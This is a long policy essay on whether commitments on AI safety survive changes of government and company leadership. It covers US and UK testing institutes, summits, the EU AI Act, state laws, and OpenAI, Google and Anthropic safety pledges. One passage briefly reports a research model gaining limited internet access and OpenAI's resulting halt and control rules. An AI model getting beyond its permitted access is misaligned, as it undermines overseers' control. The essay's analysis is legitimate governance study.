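Their most detailed example is American health insurance. In the 1930s, prepaid hospital plans won tax-exempt status. Membership of these Blue Cross plans grew from 600,000 in 1937 to more than 15 million in 1945. The growing number of people who used or worked in private insurance made a public system much harder to introduce.

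The paper also used British Columbia's carbon tax as an example of good design. The tax began in 2008 at C$10 a tonne. The province returned the revenue through cuts in income and business taxes, and shared some with towns and school boards, which would lose money if the tax ended. The design seemed to work for a long time. The opposition New Democratic Party campaigned against the tax in 2009 and lost, then raised the rate after taking power in 2017.

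But in April 2025 the B.C. government (2025) set the consumer tax to zero. Premier David Eby, a New Democrat, said it had become "divisive". The tax had lasted 17 years (Global News, 2025), well past the first decade, when Patashnik considers laws most vulnerable. It had risen to C$80 a tonne and added about 17 cents to a liter of gasoline, up from about two cents at the start. In 2017 the province had also stopped guaranteeing that it would return all the revenue as tax cuts, so the people who had gained from the original bargain had less reason to defend it.

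The prospect of opponents taking power was enough to make this tax's former supporters give it up. Canada's federal Conservatives had campaigned for years to "axe the tax", and the new Liberal prime minister, Mark Carney, removed the federal consumer tax just before an election against them. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, had promised to drop the provincial tax if Ottawa stopped requiring provinces to have one. Both governments kept their carbon charges on large industrial polluters, which drivers do not see at the pump.

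The Canadian case is a serious problem for Levin and colleagues' strategy. They want policies to start small and become stricter, but a stricter policy places a larger burden on the people who pay for it. That burden gives opponents a reason to organize, which Patashnik calls countermobilization. Levin and colleagues anticipated part of this, warning that carbon taxes tend to concentrate costs and spread benefits thinly, but they gave much less attention to what happens when opposition grows faster than support.

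| Policy | Who gained directly | What ordinary voters noticed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian carbon price | Few, since compensation was separate | Higher power bills | Repealed after 2 years |
| British Columbia's carbon tax | Taxpayers and firms, less so after 2017 | Fuel prices | Consumer tax ended after 17 years |
| US wind and solar credits | Developers and factories | Little | Cut after 3 years |
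| US carbon capture credit | Oil and industrial firms | Little | Kept |
| Australian green bank | Borrowers and the treasury | Little | Kept and expanded |
| Montreal Protocol | Makers of substitutes | Little | Kept and tightened |

None of the three measures that survived put a visible charge on voters, and each had supporters whom the hostile party listened to or needed. The wind and solar credits were just as invisible to most voters, but their supporters were too weak to protect them. With only six cases, this pattern is tentative.

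An AI testing rule would impose costs on a few developers without raising household bills, so it resembles Canada's surviving industrial charge more than its fuel tax. But those developers are rich and well organized, and they could become strong opponents as the rule tightened. Levin and colleagues consider immediate lock-in useful but optional, provided that support starts growing quickly. Private health insurance took about a decade to build its support. If Patel is right about 2030, an AI commitment made now has about four years to gain support, so how hard it is to reverse on the first day matters much more than it does for climate policy.

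## The record of government AI safety bodies since 2023

Governments made their first large commitments about advanced AI in the autumn of 2023. Britain and the United States founded the first testing offices, and by January 2025 both countries had a different party in power. Three years and a handful of turnovers are too few to calculate a survival rate, but enough to see how these commitments weaken.

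| Commitment | Turnover | What happened | Kind of outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 | Trump's inauguration, 2025 | Trump revoked it the same day | Termination |
| US center | The same, then two directors lost in 2026 | New name and tasks, then no permanent director and no published test results | Conversion, then starvation |
| UK institute | Labour's election victory, 2024 | Labour renamed it and increased its funding | Mild conversion |
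| Summit series | A new host each time | Hosts dropped "safety" from the title | Conversion |
| US–China talks on AI | Trump's inauguration, 2025 | One meeting in 2024, new dialogue agreed in 2026 | Lapse, then restart |
| EU AI Act | New Parliament and Commission, 2024 | Lawmakers postponed a large part of it | Delay |
| California and New York laws | None yet | Members of Congress have tried to override them | Intact so far |

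### The order that ended and the office that didn't

Joe Biden signed his executive order on AI on October 30, 2023. It used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make developers of the largest models report their safety test results to the government. It also gave federal agencies dozens of other tasks, many due within a year.

Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI 448 days after it was signed. The order was the only legal basis for AI developers' duty to report to the government. The Commerce Department had proposed a regulation requiring regular reports but had not finished it, so Trump had no regulation to repeal. Work that agencies had already made routine lasted better. In April 2025 the White House budget office replaced Biden's rules for agencies' own use of AI, but the new rules kept each agency's chief AI officer and required risk checks for high-impact uses.

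The testing office looked even easier to end than the order. Rob Reich, a Stanford political philosopher who worked there from April 2024 until just before Trump's inauguration, described its origins in *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance* (2025). Vice President Kamala Harris had announced the office around the time of the first AI safety summit in Britain, and its main job was to run tests that AI companies had already agreed to accept. Congress had never authorized or funded it, so the Commerce Department paid for it with what Reich called "couch change" from the department's existing budget. Reich suspected that he got the job partly because Stanford lent him to the government and kept paying his salary.

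Yet the office continued to operate after the order ended. In March 2025, seven weeks into the new administration, Reich said that as far as he knew, no company had left the voluntary arrangement and the vast majority of the staff were still there. The first director, Elizabeth Kelly, had left, but he said she and a few others had gone by choice.

Reich gave two reasons for this. First, the office concentrated on dangers that worry administrations of either party, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. Second, the companies benefited from the tests because they could say that someone else had checked their systems, which might also help them in court after an accident. Ronald Reagan similarly kept to SALT II because it was useful to him.

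Reich was a sympathetic former insider speaking very early in the new term. He also saw a danger unrelated to AI policy, because the administration was dismissing recently hired employees across the government, and that could have included almost everyone in an office about a year old.

The office's publications show how its purpose changed. In November and December 2024 it published tests of new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which it had carried out with its British counterpart before the models' release. Its most prominent evaluation of 2025, published that September, found that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek lagged behind American ones. When the Commerce Department renamed the office that June, it had made assessing rival countries' systems one of the office's tasks. The office kept its agreements to test American models, so the original work continued, but the public heard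 less about it.

### Three leaders in four months

The worst period for the US center came more than a year after the inauguration. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. Fall resigned in July, and Arvind Raman, the head of the parent agency NIST, took over as acting director.

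The Commerce Department played down the second departure. An official said that Fall's appointment had been interim from the start and that the department expected to name a permanent director within weeks (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). ABC News reported that in November the center still had no permanent director.

By August the center had also stopped publishing its test results. Its officials were later asked to report informally to a White House office, according to two former government officials. Critics fear that the administration could alter or mute findings that the industry dislikes. Others told ABC News that working closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. Both groups could be right, since the center could gain influence over the president's decisions while telling the public less.

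Turnover within one administration therefore did at least as much damage as the election. In the weeks after the change of president, the center lost its director but kept most of its staff and all of its agreements with companies. It lost its permanent leadership and its public reports in 2026, without a change of president. The two causes are hard to separate completely, because the officials who hired and fired the directors were in office only because Trump had won. But someone who counted only changes of president would record one turnover, in January 2025, and conclude that the center survived it fairly well.

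Frequent leadership changes can add up to a large risk even if the risk from each one is small. Suppose an office gets a new director every six months, and each change has a 5% chance of ending the office's independent work. The chance that the work survives a four-year presidential term is 0.95⁸, or about 66%. That is lower than the 80% chance of surviving a single change of president that has a 20% chance of ending the work.

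The center already had little money under Biden, which makes its small budget weaker evidence that it is now being deprived of funds. For fiscal year 2026, a Republican Congress let NIST spend up to $10 million on the center, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. OpenAI, a wealthy company whose models the center tests, has asked policymakers to give the center more funding and support.

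Meanwhile, other parts of the government have started similar work. In June 2026, about 17 months after he revoked Biden's order, Trump signed an order that set up voluntary reviews of new frontier models. *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives*, a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, lists the Treasury and the National Security Agency, as well as NIST, among the bodies that had to design a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. Government testing could therefore grow while the center shrinks. But outsiders cannot check classified results and would have trouble noticing if a later administration stopped producing them.

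### What the codification bill would protect

The strongest evidence that the center has support is a June 2026 committee vote to write it into law. The House Science Committee approved Representative Jay Obernolte's AI Security and Innovation Act 29 to 0. Democrats on the committee added tasks to the bill, including setting standards for AI agents and studying AI systems that do AI research by themselves. The bill would authorize $20 million a year, though Obernolte had proposed $100 million before withdrawing the idea. The committee's Republican chairman, Brian Babin, said in *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup* that the right figure was perhaps higher than the proposed increase.

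A committee vote is a small step, though, and this committee had already approved a similar bill in September 2024, which Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had all endorsed. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024) lists no action after that vote, and the bill lapsed when that Congress ended.

The 2026 bill would also protect less than its supporters might expect. Its main provisions are in the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), which the committee adopted with some additions:

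- The whole section creating the center would expire five years after enactment.
- The commerce secretary would appoint the director, with no fixed term and no limit on dismissal.
- The director "may" publish evaluations, but would not have to.
- The center could not publish information from a company without the company's consent, and no level of government could use that information to regulate the company's related activities.
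- The center would have no power to make or enforce rules.
- It could hire at most 15 experts under special rules that allow higher pay.

The bill's biggest weakness is its expiry date. A statute normally protects an agency because Congress has to act to end it, but this center would close unless Congress renewed it. If the bill became law in 2027 and each renewal also ran for five years, the center would need renewal in 2032 and 2037 to last until 2040. If each renewal had an 80% chance, the center would have a 64% chance of lasting that long, before counting the risk of repeal or funding cuts. The expiry date's one advantage is that it would force Congress to revisit a law about a technology that will have changed a great deal by 2032.

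If the bill had been law in 2026, none of the center's troubles that year would have violated it. The secretary could still have fired one director, accepted another's resignation and put the head of NIST in charge temporarily, and the center could still have stopped publishing. The bill would even let the director send assessments directly to the National Security Council and the White House science office, which would give a legal basis to something close to the arrangement that critics now complain about. It would also require an annual report to Congress on the center's budget, goals and staffing gaps. The report would help members notice if the center was underfunded, but they would still need to pass a separate spending law to fix that.

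Congress could probably do more to protect the director from removal. *Trump v. Slaughter* left open whether Congress may protect officials who only investigate and inform, and this bill would create that kind of office. Obernolte may have left such protection out to keep the vote unanimous, or because he expects the Senate or the president to object.

The bill appears not to have advanced since the committee approved it in June. In September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described a Congress without a consensus and a president still opposed to regulation. Democrats then won both houses in the November midterms. Unless the bill passes before January, its supporters will have to start over, as they did after 2024. A similar Senate bill, described in Congress.wiki's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), would also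 create a NIST center, and it would lapse at the same time.

The bill has fairly good prospects under Democratic control. Every Democrat who voted in committee supported it, and Trump has little reason to veto an office that cannot regulate anyone. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) expect in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that the midterms could bring a federal AI standard and tougher oversight of the administration. Hearings could help the center sooner than a statute would, because a committee chair can call the acting director to testify about the missing test results without passing a law.

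### Britain's institute

Britain's testing office started in the same autumn as the American one and with the same legal weakness, since it is part of a government department and has no statute of its own. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government set up an AI taskforce in 2023 with £100 million and turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November. Labour won the general election in July 2024, six months before Trump returned to office.

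Within weeks of taking office, Labour shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects that the Conservatives had announced, including a supercomputer in Edinburgh, which it revived the following year. But it kept the institute and its staff, and in its 2025 spending review it set aside up to £240 million for the institute over the next few years. By then the institute had more than 100 technical staff. In December 2025 it published a long report on trends in the abilities of the models it had tested.

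In February 2025, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He said it would concentrate on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. This was a real loss for people who wanted the government to study biased AI systems, though it may have been a small improvement for those mainly worried about catastrophes. Reich thought the change was mostly branding.

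Two offices each went through a change of governing party, and each new government dropped "safety" from the office's name within a year. One office then grew and kept publishing, while the other lost its directors and said little publicly. Neither office had a statute, so the lack of one cannot explain the difference.

The successor's attitude probably explains much of the difference. Labour had supported the institute in opposition and promised to put it into law, although it had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025. Trump had campaigned on repealing Biden's AI order. Money is another likely reason. Britain's institute had a large budget from the start, so it could hire researchers from leading AI companies and quickly produce work that ministers found useful. The American office had to prove its value with a small staff and professors on loan. Britain also has fewer large AI developers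 to lobby against testing, and the institute gives it access to American models that a medium-sized country might not otherwise get.

The British institute has not yet faced a hostile government. Its move from a Conservative to a Labour government resembles the early years of the Climate Change Act, when both main parties wanted to be seen supporting the Act. A hostile government with a majority could close the institute without a vote in Parliament by reorganizing the department. The next election is due by August 2029, so such a government may take office while the institute is doing its most important work.

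### Summits and talks with China

The first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, ended with a declaration on the risks of advanced AI that the United States and China both signed. After a smaller meeting in Seoul, France hosted the next full summit in Paris in February 2025 and called it the AI Action Summit. Whittlestone, in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, treats the change from Bletchley to Paris as the best illustration of how quickly political interest in AI safety rises and falls. US Vice President JD Vance told the Paris audience, "I'm not here to talk about AI safety." The United States and Britain refused to sign the final declaration. India called its summit in February 2026 the AI Impact Summit.

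Jess Whittlestone, who advises the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, lists several possible causes, including changes of government, competing priorities and a stronger sense of international competition. Whatever the cause, the design of the summit series made conversion easy. The summits have no treaty or permanent secretariat, and a different country hosts each one and chooses the agenda. In effect, the series gets a new leader every time it meets, so France could change the subject without having to overcome opposition.

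Part of the summits' original purpose survived in a separate document, the International AI Safety Report. The governments at Bletchley commissioned this scientific report on the risks of advanced AI, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. It has appeared before both the Paris and Delhi summits and has kept "safety" in its title. It has its own chair and writing team, so a new summit host cannot easily redirect it. It also requires very little of governments, so they can easily tolerate it.

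The testing offices formed an international network in San Francisco in November 2024, two weeks after Trump's election victory. According to Reich, the founders could have built it around shared democratic values, which would have excluded China, or around the science of testing, which would have let any willing government join. The ten founding members did not include China. In late 2025 the network also dropped "safety" from its name, and it now describes its subject as measurement and evaluation. This change may help it last, as with other technical organizations, provided the members keep measuring dangerous capabilities.

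Talks between the United States and China have been more fragile. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024 for the two countries' first government dialogue on AI. That November, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. But the two governments held no second round of the dialogue before Biden left office, and the channel lapsed without either having to announce its end.

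In May 2026 the two governments agreed to restart an AI dialogue. An administration so critical of its predecessor returned to the idea within 16 months, which is encouraging. But a promise to talk is among the weakest commitments a government can make. It has no notice period, and either side can end it by declining to set a date, as China did with its nuclear talks after their first meeting. The dialogue would be more likely to last if working-level officials met on a fixed schedule, because canceling a meeting is more noticeable than failing to arrange one.

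### The European Union postpones its own law

The EU AI Act of 2024 has the strongest legal form of any commitment in the table. It is binding law in all 27 member countries. The European Commission must propose any change, and the European Parliament and the member governments must agree to it. The Act came into effect in stages. Its rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply from August 2026.

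In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying these rules, and the Parliament and member governments agreed in 2026. Most of the high-risk rules now start in December 2027, 16 months later than planned. The rules for AI inside products the EU already regulates, such as medical devices, start in August 2028, a year later than planned. The delay did not cover the Act's separate duties for developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, which began in August 2025 and matter more for catastrophic risks.

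A change of leaders explains little of this. Ursula von der Leyen was president of the Commission both when it proposed the Act in 2021 and when it proposed the delay. The 2024 elections moved the Parliament to the right, which made the delay easier to pass. But the main arguments for the delay were that Europe was falling behind economically and that the technical standards companies needed to comply were not ready.

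Those standards were late, but the argument for postponing the rules has the same weakness as the one in Kydland and Prescott's flood plain example. Companies that expected lawmakers to postpone the rules had less reason to prepare, and the number of unprepared companies then became a reason to postpone. Companies that had prepared on time did not benefit from it, and may be slower to prepare for the new dates.

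A delayed rule, like an agency starved of resources, exists on paper but has no effect. Delay is easier to defend than repeal because nobody has to oppose the rule itself. The EU system's many vetoes did little to prevent the delay, since most of the people holding them wanted more time. For a problem like hiring bias, a 16-month delay causes limited and mostly repairable harm. If the shorter forecasts of AI progress are right, the same delay to a rule about dangerous capabilities could use up most of the time available.

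### State laws and the attempts to override them

While Congress debated, American states passed their own laws on frontier models. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a strict bill in 2024, then signed a milder one, SB 53, in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish a frontier safety framework and report serious incidents to the state, and it protects employees who warn about catastrophic risks. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a similar law that December, the RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027. Illinois has since passed one too.

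No governor hostile to these laws has yet taken office in a state that has one. The first change of governor comes in January 2027 in California, where term limits kept Newsom from running again. The larger threat so far has been preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Congress could end several commitments this way without any change of leadership in the states that made them.

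Congress and the president both tried to block state AI laws in 2025. In May, the House passed a tax bill that would have stopped states from enforcing AI laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that provision. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported a second attempt in November, which also failed. In December, Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold some broadband money from states that kept them. An executive order cannot override a state law by itself, so the laws stayed in force.

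The attempts in 2026 were more moderate and offered something in exchange. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft that Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan released in June would override state laws on the development of AI models for three years, but not laws on how people use them. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish safety frameworks covering risks that could kill or injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. California's law uses the same thresholds. Trahan's office said the bill would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois and still let state attorneys general enforce the standards. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called overriding state laws a "generational mistake" because states have acted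 when Congress has not.

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised version, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed it as waiting in committee. The bill would give rulemaking power to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). This official would also receive incident reports and license the independent organizations that check developers' work. An essay on the bill, *Congress moves at tech pace*, criticizes it for leaving out the June draft's protections for whistleblowers, without which an employee could lose their job for reporting a danger to the under secretary.

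Federal law would cover every developer in the country, and the fines in the June draft, up to $1 million a day, were heavier than California's. It would also make the whole commitment depend on one office. The commerce secretary would appoint the under secretary, so a hostile president could replace the person who writes the rules, licenses the checkers and receives the reports. The Supreme Court's ruling in *Slaughter* would make it very hard for Congress to prevent that, because this official, unlike the head of a testing center, would clearly use executive power.

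State laws spread the risk of repeal more widely than a single federal law does. When California requires a large developer to publish its safety framework, people everywhere can read it, so one surviving state law would preserve much of the benefit. If three state laws each had an independent 80% chance of surviving until some date, the chance that at least one survived would be 1 − 0.2³, or about 99%. A single federal law would need about a 99% chance of surviving to match that. But the state laws' chances aren't fully independent, because Congress can preempt all three with one act.

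The safest arrangement would be a federal law that sets a minimum and lets states go further, as many American environmental laws do. Developers dislike this because they want one set of rules, which gives safety advocates their main bargaining power. If Congress overrides the state laws for three years in exchange for a federal system, it will matter when the override and the federal system each expire. States could legislate again after the three years, but their laws would have been dormant, and the groups that pushed for them might have moved on. Klaassen and colleagues do not expect the midterms to end the patchwork of state laws, so for now a few governors and legislatures still control the most demanding American rules on frontier AI.

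## The record of AI companies' safety commitments

At AI companies, the people who abandon a safety promise are often the ones who made it. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all dropped or weakened safety promises under their current leaders. Sundar Pichai has run Google since 2015, Sam Altman has run OpenAI since 2019, apart from five days in 2023, and Dario Amodei has run Anthropic since he co-founded it in 2021.

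### OpenAI's board and its computing pledge

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. When it set up a company to raise money, the nonprofit's board kept full control and had a duty to put humanity ahead of investors. On November 17, 2023, the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Many of them also stood to lose money if a planned sale of employees' shares, which valued the company at about $86 billion, fell through. Altman returned within five days, and only one of the four directors who had voted to remove him stayed on the board.

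OpenAI's directors never accused Sam Altman of breaking a particular safety promise, so his firing was a test of the nonprofit's control more than of any one commitment. Although the directors had complete legal authority, they controlled nothing that the staff or investors needed.

Four months before the dismissal, OpenAI had promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over four years to a new team working on how to control AI systems smarter than people. In May 2024 the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune magazine, citing about half a dozen people, reported that it had never received anything close to the promised 20%.

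The pledge was also weaker than it sounded, because the promised fifth applied only to the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's total had tripled every year, that amount would have been under 7% of the total a year later and under 1% by mid-2026. The pledge had no schedule and no public accounting of the computing power used, so outsiders could not tell when OpenAI had fallen behind.

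### The 2025 restructuring

In 2019 OpenAI promised to cap its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with anything beyond that going to the nonprofit. By late 2024 it wanted to remove the cap and end the nonprofit's control. The attorneys general of California, where OpenAI is based, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, could go to court to protect the nonprofit's assets. After talks with them, OpenAI dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control.

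The restructuring that followed in October 2025 did remove the cap. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of a new public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. In return for not objecting, the attorneys general obtained several terms:

- The foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
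- On safety and security questions, the directors may consider only the company's mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- A safety committee of the foundation can stop a model's release, even if the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds.
- The chair of that committee may not sit on the company's board.

These terms are the strongest outside limits on any of the three companies, but OpenAI's foundation and company started with almost the same directors. To stop a release, a foundation director who also runs the company would have to overrule a decision he shares responsibility for. The attorneys general required only two foundation directors without seats on the company's board, and gave OpenAI a year to comply.

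The terms can change, too. One critic told Fortune (2026) that if OpenAI's structure made it harder to sell shares to the public at a good price, he would not be surprised if the company asked the attorneys general to modify the terms. Voters elect both attorneys general, and both offices were on the ballot in November 2026.

### OpenAI's safety frameworks

OpenAI adopted its first frontier safety framework in December 2023. AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* summarizes it as limiting the development and release of models according to their risk. In the April 2025 version, *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promised not to deploy a model with "High" dangerous capabilities until safeguards had "sufficiently minimized" the risks. An internal group recommends safeguards, but OpenAI's leaders, overseen by a board committee, can reject its advice. OpenAI added that it might relax its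 requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

OpenAI's most recent changes have made its rules stricter. After a research model gained limited internet access in September 2026, it stopped training and testing its most capable models for eleven days. In November it published new rules in *Managing frontier AI risk*. Its frontier training no longer has live internet access, and a central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Staff must write a safety case, an evidence-based argument that a model is safe enough, and a model needs a review before it moves from research to staff use and then to release.

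OpenAI tightened its rules without a new law or chief executive forcing it to, so companies do sometimes make such changes by choice. But its pause lasted only eleven days and followed an incident it could not easily dispute. A promise to withhold a finished, profitable model for months because of an ambiguous test result would be much harder to keep.

### Google's pledge on weapons

In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used the company's AI to analyze drone footage. Google CEO Sundar Pichai responded with principles that listed AI applications the company "will not pursue", including weapons designed to injure people and surveillance that violated international norms. Google also let its Maven contract expire.

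In February 2025, Google deleted its list of AI applications it would not pursue, which had included weapons. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, explained the change by writing that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. Hassabis had reportedly made a ban on military use a condition of selling DeepMind to Google in 2014. If so, that commitment lasted eleven years under Google's ownership.

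Google replaced its pledge not to build AI for weapons with a promise to proceed where it judged that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. The new promise is harder for outsiders to check, because only Google decides whether the benefits are large enough. The original pledge's main defenders were Google's employees, who had lost influence by then. In 2024 the company fired about 50 of them after protests against a contract with the Israeli government.

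### Nine versions of Anthropic's policy

Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy defined AI Safety Levels, sets of safeguards that a model needs once it reaches certain dangerous capabilities. In a passage PC Gamer quotes, Anthropic wrote that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safeguards fell behind.

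The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists nine versions in under three years, five of them from 2026. Some early changes came from practical experience. On its page about the policy's history, Anthropic (2026) admits to several shortfalls in the first year, including a round of tests that finished three days late. The next version extended the interval between tests from three months to six because the company had found that frequent deadlines led to rushed work.

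Other changes are harder to judge. In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before it built models at the level below. That May it narrowed its third-level security standard, which no longer required protection against any sophisticated insiders. Until then, the only insiders it had excluded were highly sophisticated ones working for a foreign state. Anthropic argued that the main danger at this level was misuse by many users, and that few employees were capable of stealing a model. That may be right, but Anthropic loosened the standard in the same month it first applied it to a model.

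Anthropic made the largest revision on February 24, 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, published by the research organization GovAI, compares the old and new texts in detail. Anthropic dropped the implied promise to pause and turned several requirements for future models, including security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model, into recommendations for the whole industry. It kept the safeguards already in place.

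In exchange, Anthropic promised to publish a report on the overall risk from its models every three to six months, and to publish a list of safety goals and grade itself against them. It describes these goals as public but not "hard commitments". Outside experts must review a risk report only under certain conditions, and according to Anthropic, its models had not yet met those conditions in February.

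### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic (2026) argued that three parts of its original plan had failed. Tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but this did not prove that they would help someone build a weapon. Slower laboratory studies ended after stronger models had come out. Governments had also done less than the company hoped. And no company could achieve some of the safeguards for future models alone, since researchers at RAND had judged the strongest level of security "currently not possible".

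Anthropic's main argument against pausing while less careful developers carried on is that those developers would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do research on the most advanced models. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Anthropic adds 3 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe and its rivals together add another 3. A pause would remove Anthropic's 3 points. If the rivals' contribution then rose to 5 because they had more customers and less scrutiny, the total would still fall from 6 to 5. The pause would increase the danger only if the rivals' contribution rose above 6.

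Anthropic has not published an estimate of this effect. It acknowledges in the policy that the situation "has not yet arisen", which means it removed the promise in anticipation of a conflict. Waiting to drop the promise until it became hard to keep would have looked worse.

Williams and Freund concluded that openly dropping the promise to pause was the best of Anthropic's three choices. The company could instead have kept the promise and paused, or kept it and used an escape clause when the time came. The first policy had allowed exceptions only in an "extreme emergency", but the second let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach the same capabilities without equivalent protection. Using that clause would have given the company a reason to play down the risk. Williams and Freund had at first reacted negatively to the decision to drop the promise, and they worried that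 other companies would copy only the weakening.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments. Some now think no AI company's safety promises are worth anything. That seems too strong, since the old policy did lead Anthropic to build better filters against biological misuse. But the company let people believe its promise to pause was firmer than it was in the written policy.

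Anthropic's old policy required a detailed argument about the risks once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher. On February 10, 2026, the company announced that its newest model had not reached this threshold, but that ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later it replaced the threshold with a much higher one, a doubling of the overall pace of AI progress. It revised the definition in April and again in July. The July version makes clear that AI can greatly speed up research without meeting the threshold if other factors keep the overall pace unchanged. Anthropic did publish a report on the risk of sabotage by the February model, as it had promised to do in any case.

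### The trust and the share offering

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is supposed to keep the company to its mission after its founders lose interest or leave. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors. They hold a special class of stock with no economic value, which lets them elect some of the directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written by the trust's lawyers and published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, explained that the trust would elect one of five directors at first, then two, then three.

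Anthropic announced that the appointment of Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, gave the trust's appointees a majority on the board. According to loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the trust soon lost that majority when one of its appointees resigned in May 2026, leaving three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. Amodei, as chief executive, could break most ties. By early October, the trustees had still not filled the board seat and had also left one of their own five seats empty. These vacancies weakened a body designed to withstand hostile turnover.

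The trust has also had a lot of turnover. Of its five original trustees from 2023, only Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health organization, was still serving in October 2026. One of the others, Paul Christiano, is now on OpenAI's board.

Anthropic first sold shares to the public on November 19, 2026. Its October filing for the sale, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), describes a structure in which the trust still elects a majority of the board. A single new share, held jointly by the seven founders, carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Public shareholders share the other 49.9% and will almost never be able to change an outcome. Employees receive stock that carries votes on only a few matters and pays nothing.

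This protects the company against an investor who buys shares to end its safety work, but much less against the founders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. Before the offering, critics worried instead about investors, because a large enough majority of them could apparently end the trust. The trust agreement was not public, so outsiders could not say exactly how.

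The share held by Anthropic's founders lapses if, for 90 days, fewer than three of the seven remain in their joint company, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. If each founder had a 5% chance of leaving each year, independently of the others, they would have a 75% chance of still holding control after 14 years. OpenAI's founders left at a rate of about 14% a year, with three of eleven remaining by August 2024. At that rate, the chance for Anthropic's founders would fall to 4%. All seven have stayed so far, so the lower rate is more plausible for them.

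According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, once the founders lose control, the directors would divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, so a hostile majority of shareholders would need years to replace the directors that shareholders elect. In the long run, the structure therefore depends mostly on whom the trustees choose. The four trustees in October were a global health leader, a national security expert, a former head of the Federal Reserve and a physicist. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety.

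### Scoring companies on their promises

In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies accepted eight voluntary commitments negotiated by the Biden White House. They promised, for example, to let outsiders test their models and to protect model weights, the files that contain a trained model. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations covered the same issues, so the change of president did not end them.

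Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored all sixteen companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). They broke each commitment into specific actions and gave credit for an action only if they found public evidence of it. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over half. The average score for protecting model weights was 17%, with eleven companies scoring zero.

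A company that guarded its model weights well but told nobody how would also score zero, so the study may understate what companies did. It could also overstate what they did, because a company can describe a practice that its staff don't follow. The scores still usefully measure accountability, since outsiders can't hold a company to a promise if it keeps secret whether it has kept that promise.

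At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies, later joined by four more, promised to publish frontier safety frameworks by the Paris summit in February 2025. They also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set. By March 2026, Williams and Freund counted twelve companies with frameworks, or 60% of the number that had signed.

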